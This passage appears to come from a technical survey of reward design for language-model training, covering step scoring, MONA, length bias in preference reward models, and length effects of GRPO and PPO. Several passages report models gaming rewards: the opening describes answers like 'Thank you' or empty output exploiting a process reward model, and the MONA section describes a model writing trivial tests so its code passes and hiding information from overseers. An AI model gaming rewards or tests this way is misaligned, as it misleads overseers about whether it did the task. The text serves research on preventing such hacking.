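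But the minimum only delayed the exploitation of step scores. After 270 updates, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that nothing followed. When the researchers added a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, AMC23. On the other four tests, the average was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% when training used only the reward for correct answers.

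### The case for scoring steps

An outcome reward makes every step of a successful solution more likely, including steps that were pointless or wrong. The reward also depends on the program that checks the answers. In a further run by Cheng and colleagues, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating the repetitive solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the detector missed. A reward model that judges steps could in principle have penalised the repetition, but the one in this run had not been trained on such examples.

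Step scores also show where a solution went wrong. If a twenty-step proof fails at step 17, an outcome reward lowers the probability of all twenty steps equally. Good step scores can avoid penalizing the first sixteen. This probably explains much of the faster learning with the minimum, although that method still penalizes earlier steps for later errors.

A process reward model's scores are most reliable when no model is trained on them. Cheng and colleagues took 1,024 answers to each MATH problem from another model and used their process reward model to pick one, giving most weight to each answer's worst step. The chosen answers were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. The model that wrote the answers had not been trained on these scores. Training a model to score highly pushes it toward steps that the reward model overrates.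 Process supervision makes training faster and feedback more precise, but it requires expensive labels and makes the policy depend on the reward model's errors.

### Approval in place of results

Another argument for judging actions is that a result can look good for bad reasons. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider what they call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through a plan of several steps, none of which would have been enough alone. An overseer who sees only the results may never notice it.

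In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, each action is trained only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for the step, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent receives no credit for later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The agent resembles the short-sighted learner in the dog experiment, except that its overseer plans ahead.

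In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed. Suppose each reward is 1 point, and the model's code always passes easy tests but passes thorough ones only half the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests, which earn 2 points, over thorough ones, which earn 1.5 on average. Now suppose the overseer's approval adds 0.8 points for thorough tests and 0.2 for easy ones. Under the new method, thorough tests earn 1.8 points at the first step and easy ones earn 1.2, and whether the code later passes doesn't affect which tests the model learns to write.

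The experiment, with ten training runs for each method, had much the same result. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write valid tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained on approval had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. Results were similar for a model that could hide an applicant's nationality in a loan summary and for an agent that could block a camera in a grid world. These tasks were built to make the hack available, so they show that the method can prevent it but not how often it would arise elsewhere.

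A theorem in the paper supports the result by showing that an agent trained this way, when choosing an action, has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to influence them all. Training this way also removes the incentive to repeat a loop of actions, because the agent doesn't count the approval it could get from the next repetition.

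The method works only if approval comes from the overseer's forecast. In the experiments, multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on what actually happened. This requirement would exclude labels like those of Gao and colleagues, which came from trying out continuations. The method also does not prevent single bad actions that the overseer likes, such as flattering a user or making a poor plan sound convincing.

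The main drawback of feedback on steps is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, and the program would have learned to avoid it. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that those systems posed limited danger. The method becomes more attractive as agents learn longer plans that people can't check.

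### A rule or the common good

Moral training raises a similar choice. Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained language-model agents on games in which two players can cooperate or defect. One of their rewards penalises defecting, reflecting duty-based ethics. Another adds up both players' payoffs, as a utilitarian would.

Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player 0. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff defects, whatever the other player does. A penalty of more than 1 point for defecting makes it cooperate instead. Rewarding the joint total also makes it cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects.

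The two rewards can favour different actions when the payoffs change. If defecting gave both players 5 points and cooperating gave them 3, an agent trained on the joint total should defect. An agent trained only on the penalty would go on cooperating, and both players would score lower. But if defecting gave the agent 10 points and the other player nothing, while cooperating gave each 4, the joint total would favour defecting, whereas the penalty would discourage it and so protect the other player.

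A rule is also easier to apply than a reward for joint welfare, because the trainer only has to see the move, not measure what both players gained. In a game the payoffs provide that measure, but outside a game the trainer would have to estimate it, and the agent could learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

*MoralReason* (2025), a later paper on moral training, reports that the agents trained by Tennant and colleagues also applied their training to other games. But it cautions that those games were too similar to the training games to show that the agents had learned a general principle. It also objects that the training judged only the agents' outputs, not their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why an agent cooperated.

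## Response length in models trained on human preferences

At every token, a language model either continues its response or stops. A reward that rises with length favours continuing, whatever the extra text contains. It has the same effect as a living bonus, because the model's output determines when the episode ends.

A simple way to describe such a reward is as quality plus a bonus b for each token:

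$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,L(y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response and L(y) its length in tokens. Suppose b = 0.002 and one of two equally good responses is 200 tokens longer. The longer one scores 0.4 more, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people choose it 60% of the time. Responses usually differ in length, unlike the robot clips described earlier, so a reward model can learn b from people's choices.

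Even a 60% preference can have a large effect on the policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. At β = 0.04, an extra 0.4 points of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model wrote the short response 1,000 times as often as the long one, the best policy would write the long one about 22 times as often as the short one. Training usually stops well before it reaches this policy.

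### How much of the improvement was length

Researchers had long noticed that responses grew longer during training on human feedback, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the growth mattered. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD uses conversations in which a program prompted a model for better and worse replies.

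To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses from before and after training into length bands 20 tokens wide. If training only makes responses longer, the average score rises but the scores within each band stay the same. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but the rise within bands averaged only 0.02. Responses from before and after training overlapped little in length, so the researchers repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty. The rise within bands then accounted for only 15% of the total gain.

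They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L_{\text{target}}} - 1\right|$$

A response of the target length earns 1 point, and a response half as long earns 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models that simulate human annotators.

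| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

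Any preference for long answers among the simulated judges can explain at most part of the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses sampled from the model before length training were longer on average than those of the trained model, yet they won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered the win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description to reach the target length. On these datasets, the learned reward models therefore added little beyond what a length target and a KL penalty could achieve.

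Training with newer reward models still lengthens responses. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward model released in 2025. The model's average response on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A version trained with their length correction scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer responses. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, training without the correction nearly tripled the length of responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9. The reward model may not be the only cause, since GRPO can favour long responses even without a reward model.

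### From raters to the policy

The preference for length is small in the training data. In the data used by Singhal and colleagues, the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models trained on these pairs relied heavily on length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

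The WebGPT data had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest. The researchers' explanation is that reward models learn little from most pairs, because the difference in quality is hard to detect. The few pairs they learn easily tend to be those where the longer answer won. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. The WebGPT reward model agreed with people on only 61.5% of pairs, about 6 percentage points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

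Singhal and colleagues tried to limit response length during reinforcement learning by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalising length and discarding long responses. In the runs where the model learned anything, responses still ended up longer than before training, and they always received less reward than under standard PPO.

Balancing the preference data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, it reduced the correlation with length to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing works only if the remaining data contain some other sign of quality that the reward model can learn.

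### When a longer answer is better

Raters may prefer a longer answer because it explains more. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request to explain something to a five-year-old, where people usually want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer is enough. They also found that the correlation between human ratings and answer length varied among forums on academia, cooking, baking and law.

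If longer answers are better on average, removing all correlation between reward and length overcorrects. Suppose quality rises by an average of 0.001 per token and the reward model adds a bonus of 0.002 per token, so that scores rise by 0.003 per token. Subtracting the whole trend leaves quality minus 0.001 per token, which favours shorter answers of equal quality. An answer that is 0.1 points better and 200 tokens longer would then score 0.1 points lower.

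A reward model's scores can still correlate with response length after a successful repair. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a 2025 paper on removing biases from reward models, the best repaired model still had a correlation of 0.468 with length on the benchmark RM-Bench. That figure alone can't show how much of the model's preference for longer responses was justified. A better test holds the content fixed and changes only the number of words.

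### Penalties and separate length scores

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount per token. If it is too large, the model can gain by giving up on the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and takes 1,000 tokens, while a wrong one earns nothing and takes 10. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, the correct answer scores −1 and the wrong one −0.02. Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

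$$r' = r \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar{L}}$$

L̄ is the average length of the group of responses to the prompt, and they set α to 0.33. If the group is just these two answers, the correct one keeps about 0.60 points and the wrong one still earns zero. This works only if rewards can't be negative, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would favour longer bad answers. Their chat experiments used rewards between 0 and 1.

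In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model. Their model produces two scores, whose sum has to predict people's choices. Extra training terms push one score to correlate with length and the other to have no correlation with it. They then discard the length score and train the policy only on the other, which they call the quality score. The method assumes that the part of the reward that correlates with length does not reflect quality.

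The change lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%, and reduced the correlation between score and length to about −0.03. But the quality score agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, and only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Because people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that the quality score still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The training terms measured correlation across batches that mixed many prompts, so a correlation near zero did not rule out a preference for length among answers to the same prompt.

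In a small study with eight students as raters, the raters preferred responses from policies trained on the quality score to responses of similar length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

### Subtracting the average for each length

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They treat each score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length, and estimate the bias from the average score of responses of similar length. Suppose responses of around 300 characters average 1.0 and those of around 500 average 1.4. A short response that scores 1.3 is 0.3 above its average, while a long one that scores 1.5 is only 0.1 above, so the short response ranks higher after calibration.

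The method assumes that there are enough responses at each length, that the bias changes gradually with length, and that true quality does not depend on length on average. If the last assumption fails, calibration removes real quality as well as bias, as in the example of the 0.003 trend. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but someone still has to decide how much to subtract.

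Calibrating reward scores raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, and the largest loss for any model was about 1 point. The researchers also used calibrated scores to choose preferred and rejected responses for training Llama-3-8B. With one reward model, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.4% with calibration and 41.8% without. A flat penalty of 0.001 per character reached 50.0%, so this simpler method achieved most of the gain.

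In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) repeated the calibration on five reward models and found a problem with how it pools prompts. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length, measured across all prompts together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models then tended to score shorter ones higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models tended to score longer responses higher after calibration.

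Calibrating a reward model's scores for length can create a preference for shorter answers. The Bradley–Terry formula leaves the average score for each prompt undetermined, so the model may happen to give higher scores to prompts that call for long answers. Suppose scores rise by 0.25 for every extra 100 tokens in a prompt's typical answer, but length makes no difference among the answers to any one prompt. Calibration then subtracts roughly 0.25 for every 100 tokens in an answer. If two answers to the same prompt had equal scores, the shorter one now scores higher, and a policy learns from these comparisons.

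### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

Another approach is to create the comparisons that ordinary data lack. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had a language model rewrite responses. Some rewrites changed only the length, while others changed only the content, for example by removing details or altering facts.

When a reward model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, the researchers shortened A to B's length while keeping its meaning. If the model then preferred B, length had probably decided the original choice. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the preference. Of about 50,000 pairs, 47% were biased. The share in ordinary data may be lower, because the researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They then trained reward models to prefer B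 to the shortened A, and to prefer original answers to versions of the same length with worse content.

The method assumes that content and length can be changed independently, that the rewriting model can do this, and that preferences between answers of equal length reflect quality. The last assumption is the most doubtful here, because a reward model relabels the answers after the rewrite and no person checks which is better.

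Training on the new pairs made the policy's responses 45% shorter than they were with the original reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. The reward model itself remained weak when people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Its agreement with them rose from 25% to 49%, so it no longer favoured the longer answer but did no better than chance.

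### Letting the prompt decide

Bu and colleagues keep the two scores from ODIN but don't discard the length score. A third part of the reward model reads the prompt and sets a weight w for it:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\,r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

They compared this adaptive method with two earlier repairs on WebGPT. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people.

| Reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer not longer | All pairs |
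|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 36% | 62% |
| Balanced data | 56% | 63% | 59% |
| ODIN | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Adaptive | 70% | 53% | 63% |

Balancing and ODIN raised accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer wasn't longer by about as many points as they lowered it on pairs where it was. Their overall accuracy still fell, because the preferred answer was longer in more than half of the pairs. The adaptive method also produced a better policy than balancing or ODIN did. With GPT-4o as the judge, the adaptive policy beat the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, while the ODIN policy won in 28% and lost in 31%.

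The method assumes that the prompt indicates how much length should count and that people's choices reveal this. But if raters favour padding on some kinds of question, the reward model can learn that preference as if it were a real need for detail. The table can't rule this out because the researchers sorted the pairs by which answer people preferred and didn't separately judge how long each answer needed to be.

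### Correct, padded and wrong answers

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because padding a solution doesn't change whether it is correct. In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K problems. For each problem, they had a language model produce a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They required only that padding should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, so scores could still vary with length.

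All five reward models failed, but in different directions. The table shows how often each preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. The last column gives the result for padded solutions after a repair.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Padded correct | Padded correct, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
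| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. Its 83.7% came from preferring long answers, and would have looked like mathematical skill in a test where correct answers happened to be longer. The four newer models wrongly favoured short answers. The researchers attribute this to the developers' curation of the training data, which was meant to remove the preference for verbose answers. Users may reasonably dislike padding, but it is a lesser fault than an incorrect answer.

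The repair removes a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues found this direction by subtracting the average activations for concise solutions from those for padded ones. The repair assumes that one direction captures most of the bias and little else. It narrowed the gap for all five models, although the improvement was not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed, except for a drop of 3.7 points for DeBERTa. When the researchers used the repaired scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K problem, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

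Skywork-Llama-8B is also the reward model Li and colleagues used when their chat models' responses doubled in length. It penalised padding in mathematics, but its scores on the broader benchmark RewardBench 2 correlated positively with length (0.267). A single bonus b can't describe this model because the direction of its length preference depends on the prompts. A length penalty tuned to counter its preference for long chat responses could strengthen its preference for short mathematical answers.

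### What replaces length

Removing the reward for length can also strengthen other preferences. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the same Skywork reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

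Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Formatting could also substitute for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several biases, alongside preferences for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

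Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence that a repair had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend training a policy on the repaired reward, or using the reward to select among many responses, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting responses. They also recommend repeating the test with a second starting model, because they proved that a repair can succeed with one model and fail with another, even if the repair gets identical scores on a fixed set of test responses.

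## Response length in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Training on a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones often makes language models write much longer answers, and sometimes much shorter ones. One cause is the way the algorithm averages its updates over tokens. Developers may also add a length penalty, because every extra token takes time and costs money.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

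GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens, L, so each token of a response with advantage A receives a push of A/L, apart from a factor shared by the whole group. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. If two right answers of these lengths have an advantage of +1, each token receives +0.01 in the short answer and +0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short right answers more per token than long ones.

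Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a remedy called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have, instead of the response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They found the division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every text fills the same number of tokens, so the division is harmless.

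In the first update after sampling, dividing the sum over tokens by the response length L is equivalent to keeping the plain sum and replacing the advantage A with A/L. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then counts as −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000, although both are equally wrong, which amounts to an action preference for length. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer response also has more tokens to add up, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. This is true of the total push on a response, which is the same at every length, but the total should grow with length so that each token receives the same push.

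Whether responses grow or shrink overall depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on right answers favours shorter responses, while training only on wrong ones favours longer ones. A model that fails most of its training problems therefore tends to write more. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, still lists the weak penalty on long wrong answers among GRPO's faults and recommends Dr. GRPO as the fix.

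### Credit for the last tokens in PPO

PPO can favour long wrong answers for a second reason. It usually computes advantages with a parameter λ, which sets how far back from the last token the credit for a reward reaches. Let R be the reward minus the value model's last prediction. If the value model's earlier predictions barely change from one token to the next, a token k places before the end has an advantage of about λᵏR. Over a long response these advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R at the common setting of 0.95, however long the response is. The average over T tokens is then

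$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For R = −1, the average advantage per token is about −0.2 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that with λ below 1, negative rewards favour longer answers and positive rewards favour shorter ones. With λ = 1, every token has an advantage of about R, so the average doesn't depend on length. But errors in the value model's predictions then add up over the response, which can make training slow or unstable.

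The theorem doesn't by itself prove that answers will get longer, because it compares values of the loss, whereas a model learns from the loss's gradient. The formula λᵏR suggests a more direct mechanism. The token that ends the response receives the full reward signal, while a token 50 places earlier receives about 8% of it. After a wrong answer, training therefore makes the model less likely to stop where it did, but has little effect on most of the earlier reasoning.

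Fatemi and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, so the reward did not favour any length. The answers nevertheless grew longer as the loss fell. When they used GRPO on four unsolvable problems, all advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. The answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter answers incurred a smaller penalty.

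Training two models with PPO on eight problems they could sometimes solve shortened their answers, without any explicit length penalty. Across four benchmarks, average length fell by 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger, but only because of large gains on a science benchmark. On the three mathematics benchmarks, both models' accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

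### Four ways to average one group

Suppose GRPO samples two right answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over the responses. DAPO, a later variant, averages it over all 1,600 tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO divides the summed loss by a constant, here 1,000 tokens per response. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the shares of right and wrong responses.

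The table shows the push on each token, multiplied by 4,000 to avoid small decimals. It leaves out Dr. GRPO's other change, which would halve the figures in that method's row. The last two columns show the total push on all tokens in the right answers and in the wrong answers.

| Averaging | Right, 100 tokens | Right, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Total, right | Total, wrong |
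|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | 10 | 2.5 | −10 | −1 | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Per token (DAPO) | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1,250 | −2,750 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 500 | −1,100 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

Huang, Zeng and colleagues regard the totals in the second row as a bias. Because the wrong answers are longer, they account for 69% of the push. GRPO gives the right and wrong answers equal total weight, but only by giving every response equal weight regardless of length. Balanced aggregation keeps the two totals equal and gives every token within each group the same weight.

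The paper classes Dr. GRPO with per-token averaging, and the two do give the same proportions within this group of answers, but they differ between groups. If the answers to another question were ten times as long, per-token averaging would give each of their tokens a tenth of the push, whereas Dr. GRPO's constant divisor would leave the push unchanged.

The papers disagree about which method is neutral because they use the word in different senses. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive the plain sum from the gradient of expected reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, all wrong answers earn the same reward, so this gradient gives no basis for preferring one to another. Huang, Zeng and colleagues want right and wrong answers to have equal total weight, which may keep training steadier. The constant divisor is neutral in the sense that it adds no preference for length. Balanced aggregation still adds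 one, because if all the wrong answers doubled in length, the push on each of their tokens would halve.

The neutral choice doesn't necessarily produce the most accurate model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the other three methods on two models and two sets of training problems. Balanced aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the margin was clear in only one (47.0%, against 44.8% for GRPO's averaging). Per-token averaging had the lowest accuracy in three. The researchers explain that per-token averaging works better when response lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, and that GRPO's averaging works better in the opposite case.

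### When the same repair makes answers longer

Removing the division by length doesn't always shorten answers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses before and after an update. GSPO takes the L-th root of the probability ratio, which puts a factor of 1/L into its gradient. Its clipping rule also discards more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate the update. Because the 1/L factor reinforces short right answers more strongly, responses shrink. When they trained the same vision-language model with both algorithms under the same settings, its responses grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

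Their fix multiplies each response's loss by L. This cancels the 1/L, so each token has the same weight regardless of the response's length, much as with the constant divisor. The average response grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for another. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 11.8% to 14.7% for the first model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the second.

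These results are compatible with Dr. GRPO's, where the same change shortened wrong answers. Dividing by length makes wrong answers longer and right ones shorter, so removing the division can raise or lower the average length. Length also depends on the training problems. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder problems to GSPO's training data, responses grew instead of collapsing, even without the repair.

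### Growing length as a sign of better reasoning

Interest in response length grew with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its answers became longer as they became more accurate, and many researchers took the increasing length as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Liu, Yin and colleagues likewise describe faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability.

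Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, so GRPO's division by length can't explain all the growth. Under GRPO, however, answers kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO avoided this and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with similar accuracy.

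In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) also reject DeepSeek's explanation and attribute the growth in response length to GRPO spreading credit evenly over all tokens. But when the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, every token has the same return, so spreading credit evenly isn't a bias in itself. The preference for length appears when GRPO divides that credit by the number of tokens, a step their own formula includes.

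Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. On the benchmark MATH-500, answers from one model studied by Fatemi and colleagues averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong. This comparison can't show that length causes mistakes, because hard problems lead to both long answers and wrong ones.

A better test compares models trained with different length controls. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalized version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On the harder 2025 AIME, two of the three models kept improving as their answers grew longer.

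The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and recorded the most common one. In versions that wrote more, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen, because individual answers varied more around it. The extra text therefore contained some useful reasoning, but a user who asks only once may not benefit from it.

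Growth in response length is weak evidence of better reasoning on its own. A developer can learn more by training a second copy with a constant divisor and tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If wrong answers account for most of the growth while accuracy stays flat, the averaging is a more likely cause than better reasoning.

### A fixed cost and one that depends on difficulty

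The simplest explicit penalty is again a fixed cost per token, β. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - \beta L$$

The Adaptive Length Penalty, one of the methods Nohara and colleagues tested, also depends on the share p of the group's G answers that are right:

$$r = c - \beta L \max\left(p, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.0001, and the model solves a problem 30% of the time by writing 5,000 tokens. Under the fixed penalty, trying earns an average reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the model does better to give up at once and earn about zero. Under the scaled penalty, trying earns 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. In general, the average reward for trying is p(1 − βL) as long as p is at least 1/G. In that range, trying is worthwhile whenever βL is below 1, however hard the problem is. If the model begins to give up, p falls and the penalty weakens.

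GRPO can undo this scaling. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, two with 100 tokens and two with 1,000. The fixed cost gives rewards of −0.01 and −0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. The scaled cost makes each penalty four times smaller, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. So on problems the model never solves, the scaled cost pushes it to write less just as strongly as the fixed cost does. *EFRame* (2025) warns that wrong answers can earn positive advantages this way just for being short, and uses rewards of 0 and 1 whenever possible. Developers could also skip groups in which every answer is wrong.

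Another approach uses the length of an answer as a sign of the problem's difficulty. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give wrong answers zero and right answers

$$r = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

where γ is an exponent, not the discount factor. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, shortening a right answer from 600 to 300 tokens adds about 0.07 points, while shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds less than 0.01. Even a very long right answer earns more than 1 point, so giving up is never better than solving the problem. The researchers trained with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, the division would enlarge the small differences between long answers again whenever all answers in a group were right.

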